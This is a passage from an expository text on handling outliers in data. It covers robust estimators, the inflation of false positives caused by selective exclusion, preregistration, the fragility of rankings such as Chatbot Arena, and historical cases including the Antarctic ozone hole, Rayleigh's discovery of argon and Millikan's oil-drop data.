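George Box objected to weighting and trimming altogether. In his view, as Huber describes it, analysts should leave the data alone and make the model robust, for instance by assuming errors with longer tails. Distant readings then have less effect on the estimate because the model gives them a higher probability. This makes the assumption about errors easier to see and criticise, but the analyst must still choose how long the tails are.

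### One badly placed point

The median's protection carries over only partly to fitted lines, because a point with an extreme x-value can still pull the line away from the other points. Median regression minimizes the sum of absolute residuals, just as the median minimizes the sum of absolute distances. Suppose ten points lie exactly on a line with slope 1, from (1, 1) to (10, 10), and an eleventh is added at (5, 1000). Median regression still returns the correct line, however high the extra point is.

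If the eleventh point is at (1000, 0) instead, the correct line misses it by 1,000. For a nearly flat line that goes through it and passes the other points at a height of about 5, the absolute residuals total only 25. Median regression therefore gives the flat line, and the slope changes from 1 to about −0.005. Because one badly placed point can ruin the fit, the breakdown point is zero in large samples. Regression based on Huber's estimator fails in the same way.

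Peter Rousseeuw's least trimmed squares method solves this problem. The analyst chooses *h*, at least about half the number of points, and looks for the line that minimises the sum of the *h* smallest squared residuals. With *h* set to 10 in the example, the line through the ten good points has a sum of zero, because the sum leaves out the eleventh point's residual. In the star cluster CYG OB1, the fitted line follows the main sequence and lies far from the four giants. With *h* near half the data, the breakdown point is about one half.

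This estimator leaves out some points that may be good. With *h* set to 8, it drops both the 14.0 and the 10.4 from the original ten readings and gives 9.95. Analysts often follow it with a second fit that restores the points close to the line. If a point far out along the horizontal axis lies on the true line, including it also makes the estimated slope more precise. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* treats flagged points as the start of an investigation into why they are unusual.

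A high breakdown point is not always desirable. Huber thought that uncritically insisting on a breakdown point near 50% was as foolish as using a procedure with one below 5%. A method that can disregard nearly half the data will do so even when that half is a real part of what the analyst is studying.

### Deletion with a guarantee in many dimensions

When each observation consists of hundreds of measurements, both the mean and the median can fail badly, and the remedy again involves deleting points. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 observations of 100 variables. In the 900 good observations, each variable independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the 100 bad observations, every variable equals 1.

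No single variable identifies the bad observations, because a value of 1 is ordinary. Distance from the true centre does not identify them either, because a bad observation is √100, or 10, from the centre, and so is a typical good one. But the bad observations all lie in the same direction, so they move the mean by 1 in that direction. Taking the median of each variable separately produces a larger error. Each median is off by about 0.14, and over 100 variables these errors combine to 1.4.

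Statisticians already knew of estimators that resist such contamination, but with many variables they took too long to compute. In 2016 the computer scientists Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and colleagues published practical algorithms and proved they were accurate. The algorithms rely on the fact that bad points cannot move the mean far without increasing the variance. If a share *ε* of the points lies a distance *D* from the good ones in some direction, the mean moves by *εD*, and the difference between the groups adds *ε*(1 − *ε*)*D*² to the variance in that direction. Here *ε* is 0.1 and *D* is 10, so the mean moves by 1 while the variance rises from 1 to 9.9.

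The algorithm, called a filter, finds the direction in which the data vary most. If the variance there is no larger than good data could plausibly produce, it returns the mean of the remaining points. Otherwise, it removes points that are extreme along that direction and starts again. In the example, the direction is the diagonal on which all the variables rise together. The bad observations don't stand out on any single variable, but along this diagonal they are about 9 from the overall mean, while almost all the good ones are within 4 or 5.

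The proof has to show that the filter doesn't delete too many good points. In one version, the filter removes each point with probability proportional to its squared distance from the mean along the chosen direction. Good points can contribute only a limited amount to the variance, so if the variance is well above that limit, most of it comes from bad points. Each round then removes more bad points than good ones on average, so the filter loses fewer good points, on average, than there were bad ones at the start.

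The guarantee requires the good data to be independent draws from one distribution whose variance is at most a known bound *σ*² in every direction. The number of observations must be large compared with the number of variables, and the share of bad data, *ε*, must be below a fixed limit, which is well under one half in the early proofs. The bad points can take any values, even ones an opponent chose after seeing the good data. Under these conditions, the error is at most a constant times *σ*√*ε*, regardless of the number of variables. If the good data follow a bell curve with known variances and correlations, the bound shrinks to nearly a constant times *ε*.

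The guarantee applies only to the estimated mean, so the filter may still delete good points. Suppose the hundred unusual observations in the example are accurate records of a real group that belongs in the study. The true variance along the diagonal is then 9.9, so the assumed bound of about 1 is false. The filter receives the same numbers as before, so it deletes the group and returns a mean that is wrong by 1.

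## Choosing exclusions after seeing the result: researcher degrees of freedom

A fixed rejection rule removes the analyst's discretion only if the analyst chooses it before seeing the results. An analyst who chooses the rule afterwards can easily end up with one that gives the answer they hoped for.

Suppose the ten readings that end in 14.0 are measurements of one rod, and the analyst expects a second rod to be longer. Ten readings of the second rod are:

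9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.2, 10.3, 10.3, 10.4, 10.5, 10.6

Their mean is 10.25. With all twenty readings, the first rod measures 0.15 longer on average, and a standard test gives a p-value of 0.72. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the rods were the same length. Without the 14.0, the first rod measures 0.25 shorter on average, and the p-value is 0.02. Many fields call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so deleting one reading produces the finding the analyst expected. The analyst could defend either choice, since Grubbs's test rejects the 14.0 and Wright's rule can keep it.

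*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the choices that an analysis leaves open, such as when to stop collecting data, which observations to exclude and which conditions to compare. In about 30 articles from one psychology journal, Simmons and colleagues found little agreement about which reaction times to exclude. Researchers had discarded responses as too slow if they took longer than 1,000, 1,200, 1,500, 2,000, 3,000 or 5,000 milliseconds, were among the slowest 2.5% or 10%, or were more than 2, 2.5 or 3 standard deviations above the mean. None of these limits is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify any of them.

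Simmons and colleagues did not think that most researchers who exploit this freedom mean to deceive. When a decision is ambiguous, a researcher who wants a significant result will tend to sincerely conclude that the option that produces it is the appropriate one.

They demonstrated the danger with a real experiment. According to their dates of birth, students who had listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than students who had heard another song (p = 0.040). The first version of the report described 20 students and an adjustment for their fathers' ages. It left out that 34 students had taken part, that some had heard a third song, that the researchers had checked the results after about every ten participants, and that the difference was not significant without the adjustment.

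### From several defensible cut-offs to a false finding

When there is no effect, a test at the 5% level still gives a significant result, called a false positive, 5% of the time. An analyst who runs several tests and reports the best one has several chances of getting a false positive. With three independent tests, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, and with six it is 26%.

Different outlier rules applied to the same data give related results, so trying several raises the false-positive rate more slowly than running independent tests would. Simmons and colleagues simulated four other freedoms, which raised the rate to between 7.7% and 12.6% individually and to 61% combined, but they did not include exclusions. Vankov simulated the choice of outlier method in *The hazards of dealing with response time outliers*, using experiments in which 30 people each gave ten responses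 in each of two conditions and random noise spoiled up to a tenth of the responses. The twenty available methods included doing nothing, using medians, taking logarithms and applying various cut-offs. When the conditions did not differ, choosing among three methods doubled the false-positive rate, and choosing among six tripled it.

The same freedom also makes real effects easier to find, which helps explain its appeal. In Vankov's simulations with a real difference between the conditions, trying four methods raised the chance of detecting it from 31% to 86%. A researcher who sees the expected effect after trying several cut-offs can't tell whether the right cut-off revealed a real effect or the search produced a false one.

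Researchers have no agreed convention for which method to use. Vankov reviewed 35 papers that one journal published on the Stroop effect, in which people are slower to name the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour. The papers used 25 different methods for outliers, and none gave a reason for its choice. Papers with the same first or last author used different methods in seven cases and the same method in only two. Vankov points out that this is not evidence of misconduct, because laboratories may have changed their practice over the years.

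### How common it is

In a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in the United States, 38% admitted deciding whether to exclude data after looking at how excluding it would affect the results. Among respondents with an added incentive to tell the truth, the figure was 43%.

Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, objected that these percentages don't show how often people do this, because the survey asked only whether they had ever done it. They put similar questions to 1,138 members of the German Psychological Society and also asked what share of their published findings involved each practice. Across the ten practices in the survey, the share of people who admitted a practice was about five times the share of findings it affected.

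They also thought the question was too broad. A careful analyst may calculate a result with and without an outlier to learn how much the outlier changes it, then decide on other grounds whether to exclude it. That analyst would still have to answer yes. The harm comes from making the decision based on which result the analyst prefers.

Bakker and Wicherts (2014), in *Outlier Removal and the Relation with Reporting Errors*, compared 92 psychology articles that reported removing outliers with 61 that reported no exclusions. The median p-value was 0.0020 in articles with removals and 0.0029 in the others, a difference well within chance. If researchers were removing outliers to reach significance, the p-values in the first group should have been closer to 0.05 than those in the second.

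However, the comparison group may have included articles that deleted data without reporting it. In 41% of the articles that reported no exclusions, the stated sample size did not match the number of observations implied by the tests, though missing answers may explain some of these mismatches. The study therefore gives no reason to distrust authors who disclose their exclusions, but it suggests that many articles don't account for all their data.

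### Removal within groups

In *Outlier removal, sum scores, and the inflation of the type I error*, Bakker and Wicherts (2014) found that removing outliers can produce too many false positives even when the researcher fixes the cut-off in advance and so cannot choose it to suit the result. They simulated comparisons of two groups, using artificial and real psychological data, and removed outliers before running the usual t-test, which compares the difference between the means with its estimated uncertainty. With scores from a short, difficult test, removing those more than two standard deviations from the mean raised the false-positive rate above 20%. The inflation was particularly severe when the simulated researcher could change the cut-off after seeing its effect.

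Even data from a bell curve, which has short tails, show why. Suppose an analyst takes a large sample from each of two identical groups and deletes every value more than two standard deviations from its group's mean. The remaining values are less spread out, so the computed standard error (the estimated standard deviation of the mean) falls by about 10%. The true uncertainty of the mean rises by about 10%, partly because the analyst has thrown away good data and partly because a group that happens to have a high mean also has high cut-offs, so it loses more of its low values and fewer of its high ones. The t-test now understates the uncertainty by nearly a fifth, and its false-positive rate is about 11% instead of 5%.

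### Removal blind to the hypothesis

André (2021), in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, attributed inflated false-positive rates to applying the exclusion rule to each group separately. A survey of recent papers in one journal showed that researchers commonly did this, though applying one rule to all the data together was also common. In simulated experiments and a reanalysis of existing data, excluding outliers within groups gave false-positive rates as high as 43%. Excluding them across groups, with one set of limits for everyone, did not raise the rate.

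Applying one set of limits to everybody is an example of hypothesis-blind exclusion, which disregards an observation's group and the hypothesis it bears on. In a randomised experiment, if the treatment has no effect on anyone, each person would have given the same response in either group, and the group labels are as arbitrary as coin tosses. Exclusions made without using the labels can then favour one group only by chance, which the test already allows for. In the bell-curve example, the shared limits still vary from sample to sample, but they move both groups' means by the same amount, so the shift cancels out of the difference between the means.

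### What blind removal does to the size of a difference

This argument assumes that the groups do not differ, while most experimenters hope that they do. *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed* (Karch, 2024) repeated André's simulations with a real difference of 0.8 between the group means. In one case, each group's data followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the sample size was 250, and the analyst removed everything more than two standard deviations from the overall mean. The estimated difference was 18% too small on average. The 95% confidence interval, which should contain the true difference in 95% of studies, contained it in only 56%.

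The error arises because the shared limits are centered on the overall mean. If the control group has a mean of 0 and the treatment group a mean of 0.8, the overall mean is 0.4 and the limits are at about −1.75 and 2.55. In the control group, about 4% of values fall below the lower limit and only 0.5% above the upper one, so the deletions raise its mean to 0.07. In the treatment group, the percentages are reversed and the mean falls to 0.73. Although every deleted value was correct, the difference between the groups shrinks from 0.80 to about 0.65.

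A larger sample makes the problem worse, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. In one case with long-tailed data and MAD-based limits, Karch found a bias of −16% at every sample size. The intervals contained the true value 86% of the time in the smallest samples and never in the largest.

Blind removal can also make groups with equal means appear to differ if their spreads are unequal. Karch gave the treatment group four times the variance of the control group and used a skewed distribution with a long upper tail. With a sample size of 250 and a cut-off of three standard deviations, the rule removed only high values, mostly from the treatment group. The treatment group's mean therefore fell further than the control group's, and 61% of the tests found a difference that did not exist. A treatment that helps some people and harms others could widen the spread like this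 without changing the mean.

The same problem affects regression, where the blind procedure looks for outliers using a model that leaves out the variable under test. In Karch's simulations, this made the estimated effect of that variable between 6% and 13% too small.

When there was a real difference, removing outliers sometimes made it easier to detect. With skewed data and a sample size of 50, the chance of a significant result rose from 55% to 95%, even though the estimate was 11% too small. Karch dismissed this gain as a product of understated uncertainty. That is fair if the analyst wants to know how large the difference in means is. But if the only question is whether a randomised treatment had any effect, the gain is real, because blind removal keeps the false-positive rate at 5% when the treatment does nothing.

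### When separate limits are better

Villanova (2023), in *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, pointed out that André had not simulated the situation for which earlier writers had recommended separate limits for each group. In that situation, removal across groups makes selection bias worse, and further simulations supported using separate limits. The suitable procedure therefore depends on how the analyst thinks the bad values arise.

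For example, suppose people take about 500 milliseconds on an easy task and 900 on a hard one, with a standard deviation of 50 on each. In 5% of trials on either task, a lapse of attention adds 400 milliseconds, so a lapse on the easy task looks like an ordinary response to the hard one. Limits set two standard deviations from the overall mean remove almost all the lapses on the hard task and none on the easy task. The estimated difference is then 380 milliseconds instead of 400. Setting separate limits for each task removes the lapses on both and gives the correct 400. Keeping every response also gives 400 on average, though less precisely, because the lapses are equally common on both tasks and cancel out.

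Nobody doubts that the hard task takes longer, so a false positive is not the main worry and separate limits are reasonable here. To use them, the analyst also has to know that lapses happen at about the same rate on both tasks, which response times alone can't establish.

André's warning about testing after removing outliers within groups still holds despite the later criticism, at least where the groups might be identical. Blind removal still protects a test of whether a randomised treatment had any effect, but not an estimate of the effect's size. Neither criticism applies to a value the analyst knows is wrong. Karch says analysts should correct or delete such a value whether or not it is an outlier. Bakker and Wicherts recommend keeping all other outliers and using a robust test, as does Karch.

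### Fixing the rule in advance

A researcher who preregisters a study publishes its hypotheses and methods, including any exclusions, before analysing the data. This prevents the result from influencing the choice of cut-off, but the cut-off can still be a bad one. The false-positive rates above 20% and the intervals that contained the truth only 56% of the time both came from a rule that anyone could have preregistered.

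Preregistration also has to allow for surprises. If a sensor fails in a way nobody foresaw, it would be absurd to keep its readings because the plan did not mention them. The researcher can depart from the plan and say so. In their comparison of articles, Bakker and Wicherts disclosed such departures by labelling each analysis that their preregistration had not included.

Replication protects researchers in a similar way when they did not know in advance which rule to use. They can explore one set of data freely, then fix every choice and repeat the study with new participants. Simmons and colleagues insisted that this replication be exact. If the second study tests the same idea with a different measure or cut-off, the researcher can again make choices after seeing the result. AI developers face a related problem when they tune a pruning threshold on the benchmark they use to report results.

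### Blinding the person who decides

Sometimes a fixed rule is not enough and someone has to judge each case. A colleague who does not know which group an observation belongs to, or how removing it would change the result, can read the laboratory notes and decide whether something went wrong. This works only if the colleague cannot infer the group. In the reaction-time example, the colleague could guess it from the value, because a response of 900 milliseconds almost certainly comes from the hard task.

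A colleague who cannot see the group labels cannot steer the result, even unconsciously, but a procedure that ignores the groups can still bias it. If the colleague deletes values merely because they are far from the overall mean, the difference between the groups will shrink, as it did in Karch's simulations.

### Reporting the result both ways

Simmons and colleagues proposed that authors who eliminate observations must also report the results with those observations included. The rule is easy to follow and leaves the choice of analysis to the researcher. In the example of the two rods, the analyst would have to publish the p-value of 0.72 alongside the 0.02, and readers would see that the finding depends on excluding the 14.0.

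Analyses with and without outliers usually lead to the same conclusion. Pollet and van der Meij (2017) compared tests on hormone data both ways, and the conclusions differed in between 6.32% and 7.62% of tests with a repeated-measures design, in which researchers measure the same people more than once. For most studies, then, reporting both results takes a sentence. In the rest, readers need both because the conclusion depends on whether the outliers are included.

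The rule depends on honest disclosure, and the 41% of articles with unexplained gaps in their sample sizes suggest that authors often don't provide it. Publishing the raw data is a weaker remedy because, as Simmons and colleagues noted, few readers will download a data set and rerun the analysis, and a researcher who leaves a condition out of the article could also leave it out of the data file. The next section covers the argument over which oil drops the physicist Robert Millikan left out of his published results, which was possible only because his notebooks survived.

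### Running every defensible analysis

Reporting two versions of a result shows the effect of only one decision, whereas a multiverse analysis runs every combination of choices that the researcher considers defensible. In *Exploring reliability heterogeneity with multiverse analyses*, Parsons ran 36 such analyses on data from three attention tasks. Each used 288 combinations of processing decisions, including cut-offs for accuracy and response time, to see how consistent the resulting measurements were. The decisions affected consistency unpredictably, so a cut-off that gave reliable scores in one data set might not do so in another.

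If a conclusion holds in all 288 versions of the analysis, it can't be the result of picking a convenient cut-off from among them. A conclusion that holds in 200 versions doesn't necessarily have a 69% chance of being true, because the versions share the same data and a researcher can raise or lower that percentage by adding more variants of one kind. The versions may also share a flaw. For example, if they all remove outliers across groups, they may all underestimate the difference between the groups.

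### How few observations carry a conclusion

A multiverse analysis tests exclusion rules that someone might defend. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, instead looked for the smallest set of observations whose removal would reverse a conclusion, whether or not any rule would exclude them.

Trying every possible set is out of the question. A sample of 400 observations contains more than a billion sets of four, and at one second per analysis the search would take over 33 years. The method instead gives each observation a weight *w*ₙ, which is 1 if the analyst keeps it and 0 if the analyst drops it. It then calculates *ψ*ₙ, the rate at which the estimate changes as that weight changes. For small sets,

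new estimate ≈ old estimate + Σ (*w*ₙ − 1)*ψ*ₙ

Dropping an observation therefore changes the estimate by about −*ψ*ₙ. To lower the estimate as far as possible, the analyst drops the observations with the largest *ψ*ₙ and reruns the original analysis. If the conclusion reverses, the analyst knows for certain that dropping observations can reverse it. If it does not, dropping some other set might still reverse it, because the formula is only approximate and can miss observations that mask one another.

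Broderick and colleagues applied the check to well-known studies in economics. In a study of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 observations, removing a single observation changed the sign of the estimated average effect on household profit. In a large experiment with public health insurance in Oregon, removing less than 1% of the sample could change the sign of some estimated effects on health. Other results held even when 5% or 10% of the data was removed.

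Removing a small set of observations can reverse a result even if every observation is correct and the model is exactly right, so the reversal doesn't prove that the removed observations are faulty. Suppose a million observations follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is 0.001, so the mean is 20 standard errors above zero and there is no real doubt that it is positive. The highest 1% of the observations average about 2.67 above the mean, and removing them leaves a mean of −0.007. The sign changes because the original mean is small compared with the spread of the individual values, and collecting more data would not alter that.

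The example also shows why dropping the influential observations is a mistake. The highest 1% come from the same bell curve as the rest, and the analyst selected them only because they kept the mean above zero. Someone with the opposite aim could drop the lowest 1% and report 0.047. Either deletion replaces a precise, correct estimate with a wrong one. The search in effect tries every possible exclusion and keeps the one that most weakens the conclusion, so it is useful for stress-testing a result but not for deciding which data to remove.

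Broderick and colleagues advise against discarding results that fail the check and suggest treating them as less likely to hold in a somewhat different population. If removing one household out of 16,500 changes whether the loans appear to raise profits, a policymaker should hesitate to expect the same effect in another town. Researchers should re-examine the household's records but keep them in the data unless they find an error.

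### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, applied this check to public rankings of language models. On the website Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams. If two models have scores *θ*ᵢ and *θ*ⱼ, the probability that the first wins is

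1 / (1 + e^−(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ))

The fitted scores are those that make the actual votes most probable. In a historical set of 57,477 votes, two versions of GPT-4 ranked first and second, and removing two votes was enough to swap them. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

| Ranking | Results removed to change first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
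| Professional basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench was much more stable than the other rankings of language models. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because it uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, while the arenas rely on prompts and votes from the public. That may be part of the explanation, but MT-bench also compared only six models, and they found that a ranking is harder to overturn when the scores are further apart. Rankings based on votes from AI judges were not consistently more or less fragile than those based on human votes.

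Both of the decisive votes on Chatbot Arena were upsets. The GPT-4 version in second place lost to two much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. When the researchers showed the answers to a newer model, GPT-5.1, it rated both votes as atypical of what users would prefer. The votes look like good candidates for deletion because they are few, surprising and probably unrepresentative.

However, the Bradley–Terry model allows for upsets. If it gives the stronger of two competing models a 90% chance of winning, each win raises that model's score by 0.1 units and each loss lowers it by 0.9, so nine wins and one loss cancel out. Deleting the loss as an anomaly leaves nothing to offset the nine wins, and the score rises above what the model's record supports. A loss to a weak opponent has a large influence because such losses are rare, and the score is meant to reflect how rare they are.

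The selection was also one-sided. The search was designed to find votes that kept the second model out of first place, not equally odd votes that had hurt the leader or helped the second model. Managers of a ranking who want to remove careless votes need to apply one standard to all 57,477 votes, whichever model each vote favours, and accept the resulting order.

The basketball figures show the same thing with data whose quality is not in doubt. Removing 17 games would put a different team first, but those games took place and their scores are on record, so nobody would exclude them just because the ranking was close.

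The Chatbot Arena votes are best read as not separating the top two models. Huang and colleagues attribute the fragility to a weak signal among noisy votes and recommend collecting better evidence, for example by asking voters how confident they are and using prompts that better reveal differences between models. Until such evidence exists, a ranking could list the two as tied without deleting any votes.

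## Cases in which the outliers were the finding, and cases in which they were not

A wrong deletion usually makes an estimate less accurate, but it can also hide a discovery. People who warn against deleting outliers often cite the ozone hole over Antarctica. Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, recorded the story as statisticians told it. In that story, NASA had the data first, but its robust statistical procedures suppressed the unusually low readings, and NASA looked at them again only after British and Japanese scientists had published. None of the colleagues Pukelsheim asked could supply any facts, but in 1990 Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone team, told him the story was a myth.

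### What NASA did with its low ozone readings

An instrument on the Nimbus-7 satellite had mapped ozone since 1978, making about 50 million measurements a year. Ozone is measured in Dobson units, and 100 units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick. Transmission errors and other faults were bound to spoil a few measurements, so the software flagged any reading below 180 units as doubtful but kept it. McPeters considered this limit reasonable because nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983.

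In October 1983 the ozone over Antarctica fell below 180 units. NASA was processing its data about nine months late, so the team saw these readings only in mid-1984, when the number of flags jumped. The instrument might have failed, so the team checked its readings against the only ground measurements available, from a station at the South Pole. The station reported 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180. The station's figure was wrong because its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths, but nobody at NASA knew that.

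Bhartia and McPeters (2018) write in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that new data from the South Pole confirmed the satellite's readings in October 1984. In December the satellite team submitted an abstract to a conference to be held in Prague the following August. But the British scientists Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin published first, in May 1985, using their measurements from the Halley Bay station.

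McPeters traced the myth to a television interview with a colleague who had not been directly involved in processing the ozone data. The myth contains some truth. The software calculated ozone using 21 standard atmospheric profiles, which covered totals from 200 to 650 units, and could not reliably process readings far outside that range. The flagged readings therefore stayed out of the ordinary results until the team extended the profiles to lower totals.

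The participants disagree about some of the details. McPeters's letter dates the discovery of the flags to July 1984, while his later article with Bhartia has NASA processing the data in June. Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017) puts the start of processing in August. Bhartia and McPeters say the team found the problem within hours. Farman, in an interview that a reader quoted below Schmidt's article, recalled that the software had flagged about 70% of the October data "but no-one was looking at it". But he also said that NASA knew about the low values before his paper came out, and that at least it had not deleted them. All these people were describing events in which their reputations were at stake, most of them decades later. The abstract is better evidence, and it shows that the team had accepted the readings before the British paper appeared, though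 not how promptly anyone had looked at the flags.

Schmidt blames the delay on poor communication more than on overconfidence in an algorithm. In October 1983 Shanklin had written to NASA to ask whether satellites confirmed the low values at Halley Bay. The letter went to a group that worked with balloons, at a different NASA centre from the satellite team.

### Flags, clusters and a faulty reference

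Because the software kept the flagged readings, the team could recalculate them. Deleting them would have introduced a bias that no later analysis could correct. Suppose five readings in one area are 150, 160, 170, 190 and 200 units. Their mean is 174, but deleting every reading below 180 raises it to 195. The mean of the remaining readings can never fall below 180, however low the ozone gets.

The team could learn very little from a single flag, since most flags in earlier years had presumably marked faults, but the pattern in October 1983 was much more informative. The area south of 60°S makes up about 7% of the earth's surface, so if ten errors were scattered at random around the globe, the chance that all ten would fall there is about two in a trillion. The instrument's readings are noisier when the sun is low, which could explain a cluster near the pole but not why flags had become so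 much more common than in previous years, since the sun is equally low every October. The team later showed maps for 3 October in two years, four years apart. Ozone had fallen sharply over Antarctica but had not visibly changed at lower latitudes, which is hard to reconcile with a general loss of sensitivity in the instrument.

When the satellite and the South Pole station disagreed, at least one of them had to be wrong, but the disagreement did not show which. The station had a good record and its figure looked normal, though a normal-looking figure is only weak evidence. People check surprising readings much more often than expected ones, so a mistake that produces an expected value can survive for a long time. The station's scientists published their correction in 1986.

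### Nitrogen that weighed too much

In an 1892 letter to *Nature*, *Density of Nitrogen*, the English physicist Lord Rayleigh reported that the nitrogen left after removing oxygen from air differed in density depending on how he removed it. One method used red-hot copper. In the other, he first bubbled the air through ammonia, whose hydrogen combined with the oxygen. The second method gave a gas about one part in 1,000 lighter, a difference well outside his experimental error.

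Rayleigh checked for the obvious impurities. Leftover oxygen could have made the first gas too heavy, but only if it made up about 1% of the gas, and a chemical test found none. Hydrogen could have made the second gas too light. Nitrogen is fourteen times as dense as hydrogen, so about one part of hydrogen in 1,000 would have been enough. Rayleigh added one or two parts in 1,000 to the heavier gas before it passed through the purifying furnace. The density did not change, so the furnace was removing the hydrogen.

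In his 1895 lecture *Argon*, Rayleigh admitted that he had at first regarded the discrepancy "only with disgust and impatience". He had since concluded that an experimenter should try to make a small discrepancy bigger. Only about a seventh of the nitrogen in the lighter gas came from the ammonia, and the rest from the air. When he replaced the air with pure oxygen, so that all the nitrogen came from ammonia, the difference grew about fivefold. He then prepared nitrogen from other chemicals and weighed each sample in the same globe under standard conditions.

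| Source of the nitrogen | Weight in grams |
|---|---|
| Air, using hot copper | 2.3103 |
| Air, using hot iron | 2.3100 |
| Air, using ferrous hydrate | 2.3102 |
| Nitric oxide | 2.3001 |
| Nitrous oxide | 2.2990 |
| Ammonium nitrite, purified at red heat | 2.2987 |
| Urea | 2.2985 |
| Ammonium nitrite, purified cold | 2.2987 |

The nitrogen from air averaged 2.3102 grams and the chemical nitrogen 2.2990, a difference of about half a percent. The nitric oxide figure is noticeably higher than the other four chemical figures, but leaving it out would only increase the difference from 11.2 to 11.4 milligrams.

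If all eight weights are treated as measurements of the same quantity, none is more than 1.3 standard deviations from the mean, and no ordinary test would reject any of them. The three samples from air, however, are all more than seven scaled MADs from the median. Like the giant stars of CYG OB1, they are a separate group. An analyst who deleted them would have obtained a precise value for the density of nitrogen but discarded every sample that contained the new gas.

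Rayleigh first suspected that nitrogen made from chemical compounds was too light because some of its molecules had split into atoms. Such atoms should recombine, so he kept a sample for eight months, but its density stayed the same. Passing an electric discharge through both kinds of gas had no noticeable effect either. That left the possibility that nitrogen from air contained something heavier. Rayleigh and the chemist William Ramsay isolated it with electric sparks and, separately, with hot magnesium, and called it argon. Argon is about 1.4 times as dense as nitrogen, so a share of about 1.1% would explain the original half-percent discrepancy, and they found about 1%.

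### Millikan's unpublished drops

The physicist Robert Millikan left out many of his measurements and still came close to the right answer. To measure the charge of the electron, he timed a droplet of oil as it fell between two metal plates, then switched on an electric field that pulled it back up. The droplet picked up charged particles from the air, which changed how fast it rose. The sum of its falling and rising speeds is proportional to its total charge. For drop 41, this sum was, at different times, 0.0653, 0.0560, 0.0466 and 0.0836. Divided by 7, 6, 5 and 9, these values all give about 0.0093, as they should if charge comes in whole units.

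In *On the Elementary Electrical Charge and the Avogadro Constant*, Millikan (1913) reported 58 drops and put the elementary charge at (4.774 ± 0.009) × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units. No drop differed from the mean by more than 0.5%. He wrote in italics that this was "not a selected group of drops" but all the drops he had experimented on during 60 consecutive days.

Millikan's notebooks are evidence against that claim. In *The scientific imagination*, first published in 1978, Holton (1998) counted about 140 runs in them, and SHiPS Resource Center's *Flirting with Fraud* gives a total of 175 drops. Millikan wrote "Beauty" next to the data for drop 41. Thirteen minutes later he started on another drop, for which his two estimates of the unit charge, one from the changes in charge and one from the total charge, differed by about 1%. He noted that the error was high and that he would not use the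 drop.

The choice mattered because the Viennese physicist Felix Ehrenhaft was arguing that some charges were smaller than the electron's. For the rejected drop, Millikan had divided 0.09001 by 13 and 0.09723 by 14. Holton points out that dividing by 12.9 and 13.9 would have made the two estimates agree almost exactly. Ehrenhaft could have used the drop as evidence for a unit of charge one-tenth the size of the electron's.

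Holton does not conclude that Millikan cheated. He argues that a researcher early in a difficult experiment has to put off judgement on results that seem to refute a promising idea, and he calls this "suspension of disbelief". Ehrenhaft's group seems to have used all its readings, good and bad, and Ehrenhaft was still publishing on charges smaller than the electron's in the 1940s.

Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, was more troubled. SHiPS Resource Center quotes his "disquieting notion that Millikan selectively analyzed his data to support his preconceptions". But when Franklin recalculated the electron's charge with omitted drops included, the value hardly changed. Leaving them out mainly made the measurements look more consistent than they were. In *Selectivity and the Production of Experimental Results* (1998), Franklin also observes that experimenters never use all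 their data, often for legitimate reasons, such as apparatus that was not working.

The physicist David Goodstein went further in a 2001 essay, *In Defense of Robert Andrews Millikan*. He argued that when Millikan wrote that the drops were unselected, he was claiming only to have used every drop with a complete record. Goodstein's evidence was that five pages earlier, Millikan had described the 58 drops as those on which he had made "complete series of observations".

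That reading fits some of the omitted drops, which Millikan lost too early to measure properly. It is less convincing for the drop he rejected after number 41. That run yielded four measurements of a change in charge, whereas the published record for drop 22 contains only three, and Millikan wrote that he rejected the run because of the size of the error, not a shortage of data. He had also disclosed omissions before, in a 1910 article that reported leaving out three drops because their values were 2 to 4% too low and suggested that each might have been two drops stuck together. PRINTEGER's *The Millikan Case* notes that the 2017 European code of research conduct counts omitting results without justification as falsification. Millikan worked under no such code, but the sentence in italics was still untrue as most readers would understand it.

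How much harm the omissions did depends on what Millikan was trying to find out. If he wanted to test whether charge comes in whole units, he could not fairly discard drops that didn't fit. If he already accepted that and wanted only the size of the unit, discarding drops on which his two estimates disagreed was much safer, because such a rule need not favour high or low values. There is also some evidence that he wasn't steering towards a number he already had. His new value was 2.4% lower than his earlier one of 4.891, chiefly because he had corrected faults in his optical system.

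The modern value is 4.803, about 0.6% above Millikan's, a difference of roughly three times his stated uncertainty. The American Physical Society's *August, 1913* attributes the difference to an incorrect figure for the viscosity of air. Millikan used that figure in the calculation for every drop, so he could not have corrected the error by keeping or deleting the discordant drops.

### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

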